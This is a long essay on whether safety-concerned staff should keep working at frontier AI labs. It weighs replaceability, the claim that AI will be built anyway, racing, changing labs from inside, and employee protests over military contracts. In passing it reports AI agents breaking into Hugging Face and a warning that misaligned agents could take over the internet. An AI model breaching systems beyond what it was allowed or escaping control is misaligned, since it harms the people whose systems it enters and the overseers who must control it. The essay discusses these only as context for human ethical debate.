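Signing the statement was easy for most people because their employers endorsed it and it didn't require signatories to change what they were doing. They could sign and keep training new models. Critics can fairly say that signing lets a worried employee put off a personal choice until a law is passed, which may never happen.

This is most awkward for the signers who are most alarmed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, noted that AI companies aim to build things smarter than humans, which nobody knows how to control, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". For someone who believes that, the hope of future regulation doesn't seem a strong enough reason on its own to keep working at a lab. There may well be another reason, such as the value of the safety work they can do there.

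Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly complains that Amodei is very concerned about all this but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race, but thinks that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself and that outside monitors have little effect unless a government can punish the companies they monitor. If so, Amodei's critics and the signers of the July statement want much the same thing from the US government.

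The best reply to the charge of evasion is that people who ask for binding rules are asking for limits on their own work. Many lab employees own shares that a serious slowdown could make less valuable. The strangers in Virginia Held's example were at fault because they never organised, but more than 1,300 employees of rival companies have at least begun to organise. People who sign can also still accept responsibility themselves. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, wrote in his comment that every individual has a responsibility for how people develop and use AI.

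This reply works better for some signers than for others. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for binding oversight of AI development "now", which is more definite and potentially more burdensome than asking for tools that might be used later. A signer who explains alarming test results to legislators, or who objects when their employer tries to weaken a bill, is doing more than postponing a choice.

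Even a sincere belief in regulation excuses only the failures that can't be fixed without it. Companies can take some safety measures on their own. Amodei has promised outside evaluators much the same access as employees, whatever other companies do, and OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An employee at either company can say that a long slowdown has to wait for a law, but not that every missing safeguard does.

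### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government had already shown it could stop a frontier model. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in summer 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. But the administration acted case by case, with few published rules. It restricted who could use finished models, while the July signers were worried about how fast companies build the next ones.

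Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes lawmakers of both parties who wanted more guardrails but doubted that Congress could agree on any. Some states had passed their own laws. Lehane names laws in California, New York and Illinois that OpenAI supported, and says the company now backs some Californian bills it had declined to endorse. California's main frontier law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but doesn't limit how fast they train models.

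President Trump's position shifted during the autumn. In September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House later published an accord recommending embedded evaluators across the industry, and that it had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes a federal bill more likely in 2027, but Trump could veto it.

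Other governments had mostly made proposals. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres asked on 23 November for a global framework with independent oversight. A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Neither proposal was binding on any company when it was announced.

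Even if these efforts succeed, they may come too late. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That period ends in September 2027, two months before Guterres's deadline for a framework, which countries would then still have to implement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio doubts that regulation will come in time and thinks safety-minded staff should leave the frontier labs.

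Trump, an elected president, has rejected robust regulation. Employees who appeal to democratic authority could accept that as the public's decision and carry on with a clear conscience. That is harder for the July signers, because they told the same government that the world might need to slow down and had no means of doing it. If they still believe that, Trump's refusal hasn't reduced the danger, and people inside the companies are, for now, best placed to reduce it.

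## The claim that it will be built anyway

A lab employee who has lost faith in the company and expects little from governments may still doubt that refusing to do the work would change anything. People usually express this doubt as "it will happen anyway", a phrase that combines several claims that need different evidence.

Replaceability is the claim that if one person declines a job, someone else will do much the same work. Whether it is true depends on who would get the job, how well they would do it and what they would have done otherwise.

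Inevitability is the claim that the technology will be built whatever any one person, company or country does. Whether it is true depends on how many organisations could build it independently, and on whether governments could agree to stop and could catch anyone who cheated. Facts about hiring don't settle either question.

One argument is that a cautious developer should stay at the frontier because otherwise a less cautious one will lead. Anyone making this argument needs to compare the companies, give some reason to think the cautious one would use its lead to be careful, and estimate how much its presence speeds up everyone else.

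One of these claims can be true when another is false. Every chemist in a nerve gas factory may be replaceable even though a treaty could close the factory. A researcher may be irreplaceable at a company whose rivals will build the same thing a year later.

The claim that AI will be built anyway also fits badly with the argument that a less careful rival would otherwise build it. If nothing a company does can affect the outcome, its carefulness can't either. Someone who accepts both has to think that AI is certain to come but that how much harm it does isn't settled. This is roughly Dario Amodei's position. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on how people build it.

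### What Coxon and Marks report

Before he resigned, Jacob Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried serious risks. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among those who stayed. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control of the whole thing.

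These colleagues seem to believe that the race is inevitable more than that they are replaceable, since Coxon describes them as resigned to the race and doesn't mention anyone who would take their jobs. They still feel responsible for doing their own work carefully, but they no longer think it is up to them whether the race continues.

Samuel Marks gave a different explanation the same week. He wrote that AI developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers". Marks expects his own safety research to do some good, so he isn't a fatalist. Coxon's resignation post, which Nolan quotes, similarly describes Anthropic's staff as people who understand the danger but think no rival would act as responsibly. This explanation is more credible because both Coxon, who left, and Marks, who stayed, give it.

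Both were describing mainly Anthropic. Coxon told TIME that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes. Such people don't need the argument that AI will be built anyway. His account of fatalism is also second-hand. It comes from colleagues explaining to him why they weren't leaving too, and some of them may have found it easier to admit to fatalism than to wanting their shares.

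### The replaceability sum

Suppose a researcher who would have done 10 units of work leaves, and the replacement does 9. If the replacement comes from outside the frontier labs, the field loses only 1 unit. But the replacement might come from a similar post at another lab, where they were also doing 9 units. If that post then stays empty, the field loses those 9 as well. Let *p* be the chance of this. The expected loss to the field is then

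10 − 9(1 − *p*)

which is 1 unit if *p* is 0, 5.5 if it is 0.5, and 10 if it is 1. When *p* is 1, the company that lost the researcher is only 1 unit worse off, but the field has lost as much as if nobody had replaced them.

The assumption that the other post stays empty matters a great deal. Suppose instead that labs fill every vacancy the same way, with someone nine-tenths as productive as the last person, who comes from another frontier post with chance *p*. The total loss *L* is then 1 + 0.9*pL*, so *L* = 1/(1 − 0.9*p*).

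| Chance that a replacement comes from another frontier post | Loss if that post stays empty | Loss if labs keep refilling posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

If half of the replacements for departing lab employees come from outside the field, a chain of hires soon reaches an outsider and the field recovers most of the lost work. The field never recovers that work if every replacement comes from another lab, because each hire leaves another vacancy.

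A delay in hiring a replacement adds to the loss. If the 10 units would have taken two years and the company needs three months to hire someone, the replacement has time to do only about 7.9 units. Even with *p* at 0, the loss roughly doubles, from 1 unit to 2.1. But a researcher who leaves one frontier lab for another may do most of the 10 units there, so the field would lose very little.

If a replacement would do nine-tenths of an employee's work, the employee's own effect is small, whether the work makes models more powerful or safer. So an employee can't easily argue both that staying does no harm because anyone could do the job and that staying does a lot of good. The two claims are compatible only if the replacement would do the harmful part of the job about as well and the safety part much worse.

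### How scarce are top researchers?

Nobody seems to have measured *p*, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that such offers were only for a few senior people. Offers that large suggest the people who get them are hard to replace, but high pay is weaker evidence of this than it looks. If a model earns tens of billions of dollars, a researcher who makes it 1% better is worth hundreds of millions to the company. That is true even if the next candidate would have made it 0.9% better, in which case hiring them instead would lose the company only a tenth of that value.

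The number of vacancies may matter more. The sum depends on a company having a fixed number of posts, so that a departure creates an opening for someone it would otherwise have turned away. That may not be true of OpenAI, which has hundreds of open posts. If a lab is already hiring everyone who is good enough, whoever fills the leaver's post would otherwise have filled another one, so the lab ends up one researcher short and loses the full 10 units. If computing power or money limits the number of posts instead, replaceability is much more plausible. Which of these is true could vary between teams in the same company.

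Labs also compete for the same recruits. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. That request makes sense only if many of them had other offers, at least some presumably from rival labs. For posts like these, *p* is probably well above 0, but it is probably also below 1, because labs hire from universities too. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise to govern AI as professors and students move to the companies. So hiring a replacement from a university may take almost no talent from the frontier labs but still leave the public with less expertise.

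AI agents may make some employees easier to replace and others harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Anthropic had reduced the share of junior posts in its technical hiring, and its hiring managers increasingly wanted judgement and autonomy rather than technical expertise. An engineer who mostly writes code to someone else's design may therefore be replaceable by software, without leaving a vacancy anywhere. The few people who decide what the agents should work on are probably harder to replace than before.

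### Leaving together

A mass departure could stop a project, even though a single departure may do little. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a model, each doing 10 units of work. The company would replace up to 299 leavers but would abandon the model if 300 or more left. A researcher is pivotal, meaning that their choice alone decides the outcome, if exactly 299 others leave. If the number of other leavers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 499, the chance of being pivotal is 1 in 500. Leaving therefore prevents an average of 20 of the project's 10,000 units, twice what the researcher would have done.

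Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a tiny chance still matters when the stakes are very high. A nuclear engineer, for example, would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

On an ordinary day, though, almost nobody is leaving. The chance that exactly 299 others will leave might be one in ten million, which would mean that one more person leaving prevents an expected thousandth of a unit through this route. One person's decision is also unlikely to change the result when nearly everyone joins. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, any one of them could probably have refused to join without changing the result.

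The group argument is most convincing when people are trying to organise a departure and don't know whether enough others will join. They could sign a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to leave only if 299 others do. Nobody who signs then has to quit alone, although managers might learn who signed.

Replacements would also be much harder to find if many researchers left at once. A company that can replace any one of them can't necessarily hire 300 good researchers in the same month without emptying posts at its rivals. The potential replacements face a similar choice, and each can say that someone else will take the job. If they all rejected that excuse, the posts would stay empty.

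### George, the bandits and the torturers

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI labs existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist with a young family who is struggling to find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the work will go on without him and the job would otherwise go to someone keener who would push the research further.

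If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would progress more slowly. Williams thinks this overlooks the important idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does". George's opposition to these weapons is part of how he lives, and he can't treat it as one preference to weigh against the effects of what another chemist would do. Williams calls this George's integrity. It explains why George may refuse even if he is replaceable, but it doesn't show that everyone must, and it gives an engineer who is untroubled by the work little reason to refuse.

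The colleague's argument also depends on George being bad at the job, or at least slow, and most lab employees are neither. In the replaceability sum, the employee does 10 units and the replacement does 9, so an employee who stays advances the research more than the replacement would. A pretraining researcher who fears the technology but works as hard as anyone to make it more powerful can't claim to be holding it back.

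Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a different excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty afterwards, each bandit takes just one bean from every plate on the next raid. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as they did after the first raid.

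Glover concludes that a person who contributes a hundredth of a harm has done a hundredth of it, even if nobody could perceive that part alone. This is a good reply to a lab employee who says that one small improvement to a huge model doesn't matter. If a thousand such improvements bring a dangerous model forward by a year, each brings it forward by about nine hours on average.

Glover's argument that tiny harms add up, as when many bandits each steal one bean, doesn't answer the claim that someone else would do the work, because in that case the same bean would disappear whoever took it. He considers Solzhenitsyn's principle that a lie may come into the world, "but not through me", but is reluctant to make it an absolute rule, since following it could sometimes make things worse for others. He puts more weight on side effects. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking the job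 may make it look respectable. This argument is stronger for a well-known researcher than for an unknown one, because more people notice what they do.

Parfit proposes that an act which harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit also imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they inflict agony, and Parfit thinks each of them acts very wrongly.

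Parfit's principle is the most serious objection to a lab that says its rivals would have built the same dangerous model. The rivals could say the same about the lab, and they would all be right, as both gunmen would be. But the principle applies to acts that together cause harm. A company that made the joint outcome less harmful would be more like someone who joined the torturers to turn the dial down, and whether any lab is doing that is a question of fact. The principle also doesn't settle how to judge an employee whose possible replacements haven't done anything yet. Showing that this employee acts wrongly probably requires an argument about complicity.

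### Could the world decline to build it?

The colleagues Coxon describes may be right that they can't stop AI from being built, but wrong that nobody can. No engineer can stop it, and perhaps no company can either. But if the United States and China both decided not to build a more powerful kind of AI and could check on each other, it probably wouldn't arrive for a long time.

Past attempts to restrain technologies have had mixed results. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. But no scientist has credibly reported cloning a human being in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep,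 although many laboratories could have tried. Human cloning has little commercial or military value, though, so AI is much harder to restrain.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. These are separate objections, and someone who thinks a pause would be bad has less reason to find out whether it is possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says research should pause as soon as possible, and the time should be used to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. His plan risks some of that lead,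 but it would at least test whether the race is inevitable.

The claim that AI will be built anyway is a reason to think that stopping is futile, but it doesn't justify hurrying, because people can still affect when AI arrives. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. By that reasoning, someone who helps AI arrive a year sooner may do great harm even if its arrival was inevitable.

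Bengio also points out that Altman told the UN Security Council "We have a choice in front of us", and says the heads of the big labs don't act as if they believe this. Fatalism can be self-fulfilling, because if the people best able to organise a slowdown all think it impossible, none of them will try.

### When a careful company should compete

In the two-lab model, a company has a selfish reason to race. The less-careful-rival argument adds a moral reason, but it holds only under certain conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that competing gives the careful company an even chance of leading. If competing had no other effect, it would reduce the risk from 20% to 15%.

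But another competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the hurry adds 3 percentage points of risk whoever leads, the total risk is 18% and the careful company has still made the world safer. If it adds 8 points, the total is 23%, and the world would have been better off without the company, even though it is more careful than its rivals. Competing is worthwhile only if the chance of leading, multiplied by the reduction in risk from being careful, exceeds the risk that the extra competition adds.

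The benefit may be smaller than a company thinks, because competition also makes careful companies less careful. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and considers it partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio rejects the argument, saying that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. His objection doesn't quite refute the argument, since a 10% risk is still better than a 20% one, but it does make it hard to feel reassured, whichever company is ahead.

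The company must also be willing to use up its lead on safety research. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the idea that careful companies must stop alone and worried employees must quit, whatever the consequences. Alexander would prefer a global pause but wants a backup plan in case that fails. Under this plan, the careful companies would agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival, perhaps six months, and use that time for alignment research on very advanced models. They would release their own system just before the rival caught up.

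A company that stopped early would have no lead to use this way. But the plan is dangerous, as Alexander admits, and the lead won't make anyone safer unless executives recognise the last safe moment and then hold back the most valuable product in the world.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic would find this easy. He joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) says the company began with a sincere belief that careful people should be the ones to develop AI. He thinks that belief gradually made it easier to justify almost anything that kept Anthropic ahead.

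By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh was disturbed that the company seemed so reluctant to make any decision that might let it fall behind.

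He believes Anthropic sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers who trained their own models on the outputs of its models, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. All of this is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how fast the other developers would have moved without Anthropic, which is the most important number in the sum above.

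Zarkesh's argument about mistrust is more original. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. He worries that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because the more charitable it is towards OpenAI, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. He felt the same pressure. As rival companies came to share more of Anthropic's fears, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work he had been proud of was making the world worse. He recognised only after he left how far he had been reasoning towards the answer he wanted.

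This matters because any agreement to slow down will need some trust. Zarkesh gives the example of OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which he calls an olive branch. These losses measure how well the models predict text, and labs normally guard them closely. He concedes that a limit based on this measure might suit OpenAI commercially, and that the measure would be only a rough guide to danger. He fears that Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to any mechanism that threatened its lead, and might not be able to tell whether safety or competition motivated it.

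Zarkesh's criticism could still be wrong about OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left that company because they didn't trust it with safety, and their distrust may be justified even though it is convenient. But if he is right about the incentive, Anthropic's low opinion of its competitors is weak evidence that they deserve it, and an employee who relies on the argument about less careful rivals should check that opinion with people outside the company.

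### What a leading company can do for safety

Amodei defends Anthropic with what he calls a race to the top. He says that when a company adopts a responsible practice and a few recruits say they chose the company for that reason, its competitors almost always become interested in the practice soon afterwards. Rivals can also copy published safety research, and a company at the frontier gets more attention from legislators. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field.

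Zarkesh accepts much of this. He credits Anthropic with setting important precedents on safety and transparency, doing valuable alignment research and working with politicians on regulation. But he objects that setting an example may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

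They may both be right about different kinds of safety measure. A competitor that is losing recruits will copy a popular practice even if it dislikes Anthropic, so the race to the top can still spread practices like publishing test results. The race is much less likely to spread a long delay, which sets a lab back far more and may not help with recruiting at all. The labs would need an agreement or a law to bring about a long delay, and the mistrust Zarkesh describes would do the most damage there.

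Anthropic's training delay is a test of this claim. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Zarkesh counts it as a real sacrifice, along with the company's transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety work. If competitors match the delay, Amodei will have good evidence that a leading company can slow the others down. If they use it to catch up, the fatalists will feel vindicated, although one company's delay is a poor test of what a binding agreement could do.

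Nate Soares, a longstanding critic of the labs, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you could do it more safely than the competition. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he insists that anyone who takes this on has an even greater responsibility to "*change the circumstances*". That seems right. A company that says the race forces it to build should be doing more than anyone else to end the race, and by that standard a lab that lobbied against binding rules could no longer use the race as an excuse.

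A good argument for the company may not justify everyone's work there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, compared the world with and without the company and felt worse about the world without it, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He added that this didn't settle whether he should take the job, since a person can do good work at a harmful organisation. Conversely, Anthropic might make the world safer overall while a particular engineer there mostly speeds up AI development. That engineer would need a better reason to stay than the company's overall benefit.

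## Staying in order to change the company

An engineer whose work mostly speeds up AI may still hope to make the company more careful. A safety researcher has a more direct reason to stay, because somebody has to do the safety work and much of it is done inside the labs. Either can argue for staying without believing that the company does more good than harm.

### What insiders can do

The career advice charity 80,000 Hours sets out the argument in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024). Safety researchers at a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would elsewhere. People who write safety policies there can talk to the teams that have to follow them. These jobs are hard to fill, so someone who does one well might reduce the danger even at a company that is increasing it overall.

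Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, went further in an interview with Rob Wiblin that July, arguing that a company at the frontier can invent safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and can study its own models to find out how dangerous AI is and tell the world. If everyone who shares his fears avoided AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly, because many of the remaining developers don't believe in the risks and would be delighted to have less competition.

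If Karnofsky is right, the two-lab model is misleading, because it assumes both labs would rather slow down together than race. His claim is now weaker in one respect, because the heads of Anthropic's main rivals have since backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. They may not have meant it, but it is no longer obvious that they would refuse a joint slowdown. Karnofsky also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, because he is married to its president.

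80,000 Hours has many reservations about its own advice. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs, including those in sales and fundraising, mainly speed up progress towards dangerous systems. It recommends avoiding them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Even alignment research can speed up this progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably accelerated the field. 80,000 Hours also doesn't accept that harmful work is excusable because someone else would otherwise do it.

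80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice on changing a company from within. Its 2023 list of the main advantages of working at a lab included the chance to shape the lab's approach to governance, security and standards. The 2024 list omits this, and the article says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

The main argument for staying at an AI lab to change it is that employees have better access, but executives decide who gets that access. In spring 2024, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, reportedly in part because their team never got the 20% of computing power that the company had publicly promised it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

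80,000 Hours offers much more support to someone who stays to do safety research than to someone who builds products and hopes to make the company act more ethically. In August 2026 its job board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. A forum post, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, objects that even safety listings give free marketing to a company that has behaved badly. That is a real drawback, and the researcher who takes the job may never notice it.

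### Hubinger and Marks

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both confirmed the danger that Jacob Coxon described when he resigned, but stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk and admitted, in a statement quoted by Axios, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also admitted that the company wasn't clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger uses "we" to include himself among the people who have to solve the problem. But his belief that Anthropic is trying its best answers only part of Coxon's complaint, because a company can try its best at something it shouldn't be attempting yet. Hubinger's post didn't explain why he stays. In an earlier forum comment, he called Anthropic "very good" and said its founders had set out to make AI go well, but warned readers that he works there.

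Marks was more explicit about his reasons, saying he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. He conceded that developers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. Insofar as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models.

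Marks blames commercial pressure and the race, not any particular executive. He takes responsibility for his own research but looks to collective action to address the pace of the whole industry, and he signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. This division is coherent, but it gives him no obvious way to respond if his research succeeds and Anthropic uses the results to justify going faster.

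A third safety researcher at Anthropic, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Benton has since left the company.

The replies show that senior staff at Anthropic can criticise the company's preparations in public and keep their jobs, at least for a while. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a gaffe or fear marketing before the company's share sale. The marketing theory is hard to reconcile with his admission that Anthropic has no plan, which is unlikely to attract investors, though a company can benefit from an employee's honesty without having asked for it.

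Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September, though he expected that building superintelligence without much better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it. As a director, he has more power to change the company than most employees, because he has a vote and they can only make requests. Even a majority of the directors may still lose a dispute with staff, as happened in 2023.

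### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees of both responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*.

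The Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to permit the same two uses. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and the letter was meant to remove that uncertainty.

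The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google signed the open letter early on. The total soon passed 450, and Fortune (2026) put it at nearly 900 by 10 March. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that when the total was about 450, almost 400 of the signatories worked at Google and roughly half were anonymous. Less than a quarter of signatories were anonymous on the July statement, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. People may hide their names more often when signing could annoy their employer, although the open letter's signatories also had the government to worry about.

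At first OpenAI seemed to agree with them. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, OpenAI signed a deal that allowed "all lawful use" of its models. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, left over the controversy. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The staff's objections and the customer boycott may each have helped to win that concession.

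Google's staff had less success. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that in April hundreds of the company's AI researchers asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Google signed a classified deal for "any lawful purpose" anyway. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon doesn't have to comply. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought Google would even have to remove technical safeguards if they blocked a lawful use the government wanted.

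Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal from inside the company, and called the result "shameful". Another DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them. The case for staying assumes that insiders know what their company is doing. They often know a lot about its models, but may learn about a contract from the newspapers.

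*We Will Not Be Divided* called on companies to restrain a government, whereas the July letter sought a government's help in restraining companies. Someone who thinks elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable might find the earlier letter presumptuous, because nobody elected Google to make that decision. But when a company declines to supply a service, the government can still look elsewhere or pass a law. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law lags behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. An employee could consistently sign both letters, on the principle that neither companies nor governments should use very powerful AI without an outside check.

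### Project Maven

Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Google's involvement, and several resigned. The leadership resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Google also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

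The protest against Project Maven is one of the clearest cases of employees changing a company from within, because Google gave up a valuable contract that its leaders had just been defending. The resignations probably helped too. The protest affected Google more than the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors.

Employees had won a promise about weapons and surveillance in Google's principles, but executives kept the power to rewrite them. The promise lasted between six and seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025. The classified deal followed a little over a year later.

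Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says the company learned from the episode. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs have weakened their position too. Google can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to order military contractors to stop using its products. Refusing could therefore do Google much more harm in 2026 than in 2018, when it lost a contract.

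A successful protest may therefore make the next one harder. Employees seeking a concession would do better to ask for one that is hard to reverse, such as a contract term or a right for staff to be told before the policy changes.

### Telling influence from reputation

An employee who stays to change a company needs a way to tell whether it is working. Agreement from managers isn't enough, because they may have already planned the same change. The employee could keep a private log of every change they ask for and, before hearing the answer, estimate the chance that the company would have made it without them. If they ask for ten changes in a year and the estimates add up to five, about five of the changes would have been expected anyway. If the company makes six, the employee's influence comes to about one decision, although they might remember persuading the company six times.

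The employee should also record what each change cost the company. Karnofsky compares the work to campaigns in which a few protesters could get a large firm to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. He says this works only because the measures are cheap, and guesses that firms have kept perhaps half of the promises or a bit more. Joe Carlsmith, who went to Anthropic to help design its model's character, is also wary of plans that rely on the company doing good things that would seriously hurt its commercial success (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, 2025). If the log contains six cheap changes and no delayed launches, the employee may be improving the company without influencing its most dangerous decisions.

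Critics call it "safety-washing" when a company uses safety work to look more responsible than it is. One warning sign is that the company mentions its safety team to recruits and journalists but doesn't show the team important plans until it has settled them. Another is a gradual change of duties. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try other roles. Broken promises of computing power, as at OpenAI, are easier to check than whether people are sincere.

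Public criticism is a less reliable test of an employee's influence than it appears. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the company has a serious chance of causing or playing an important part in human extinction. He wanted to limit how much endorsement people would read into his move. Anthropic deserves credit for hiring him, but hiring him also made the company look open-minded. An employee can be influential and also good for the company's image, so a better test is whether the company ever acts on criticism that brings it no credit.

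Employees are also poor judges of their own independence. When commenters challenged Carlsmith about accepting shares, another Anthropic employee replied that he hardly ever thought about the value of his own shares when he argued for costly measures. Someone answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed and said his colleagues and his secure, high-status job probably biased him much more than the shares did. That is plausible, and it makes an outside opinion more necessary.

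### Deciding in advance when to leave

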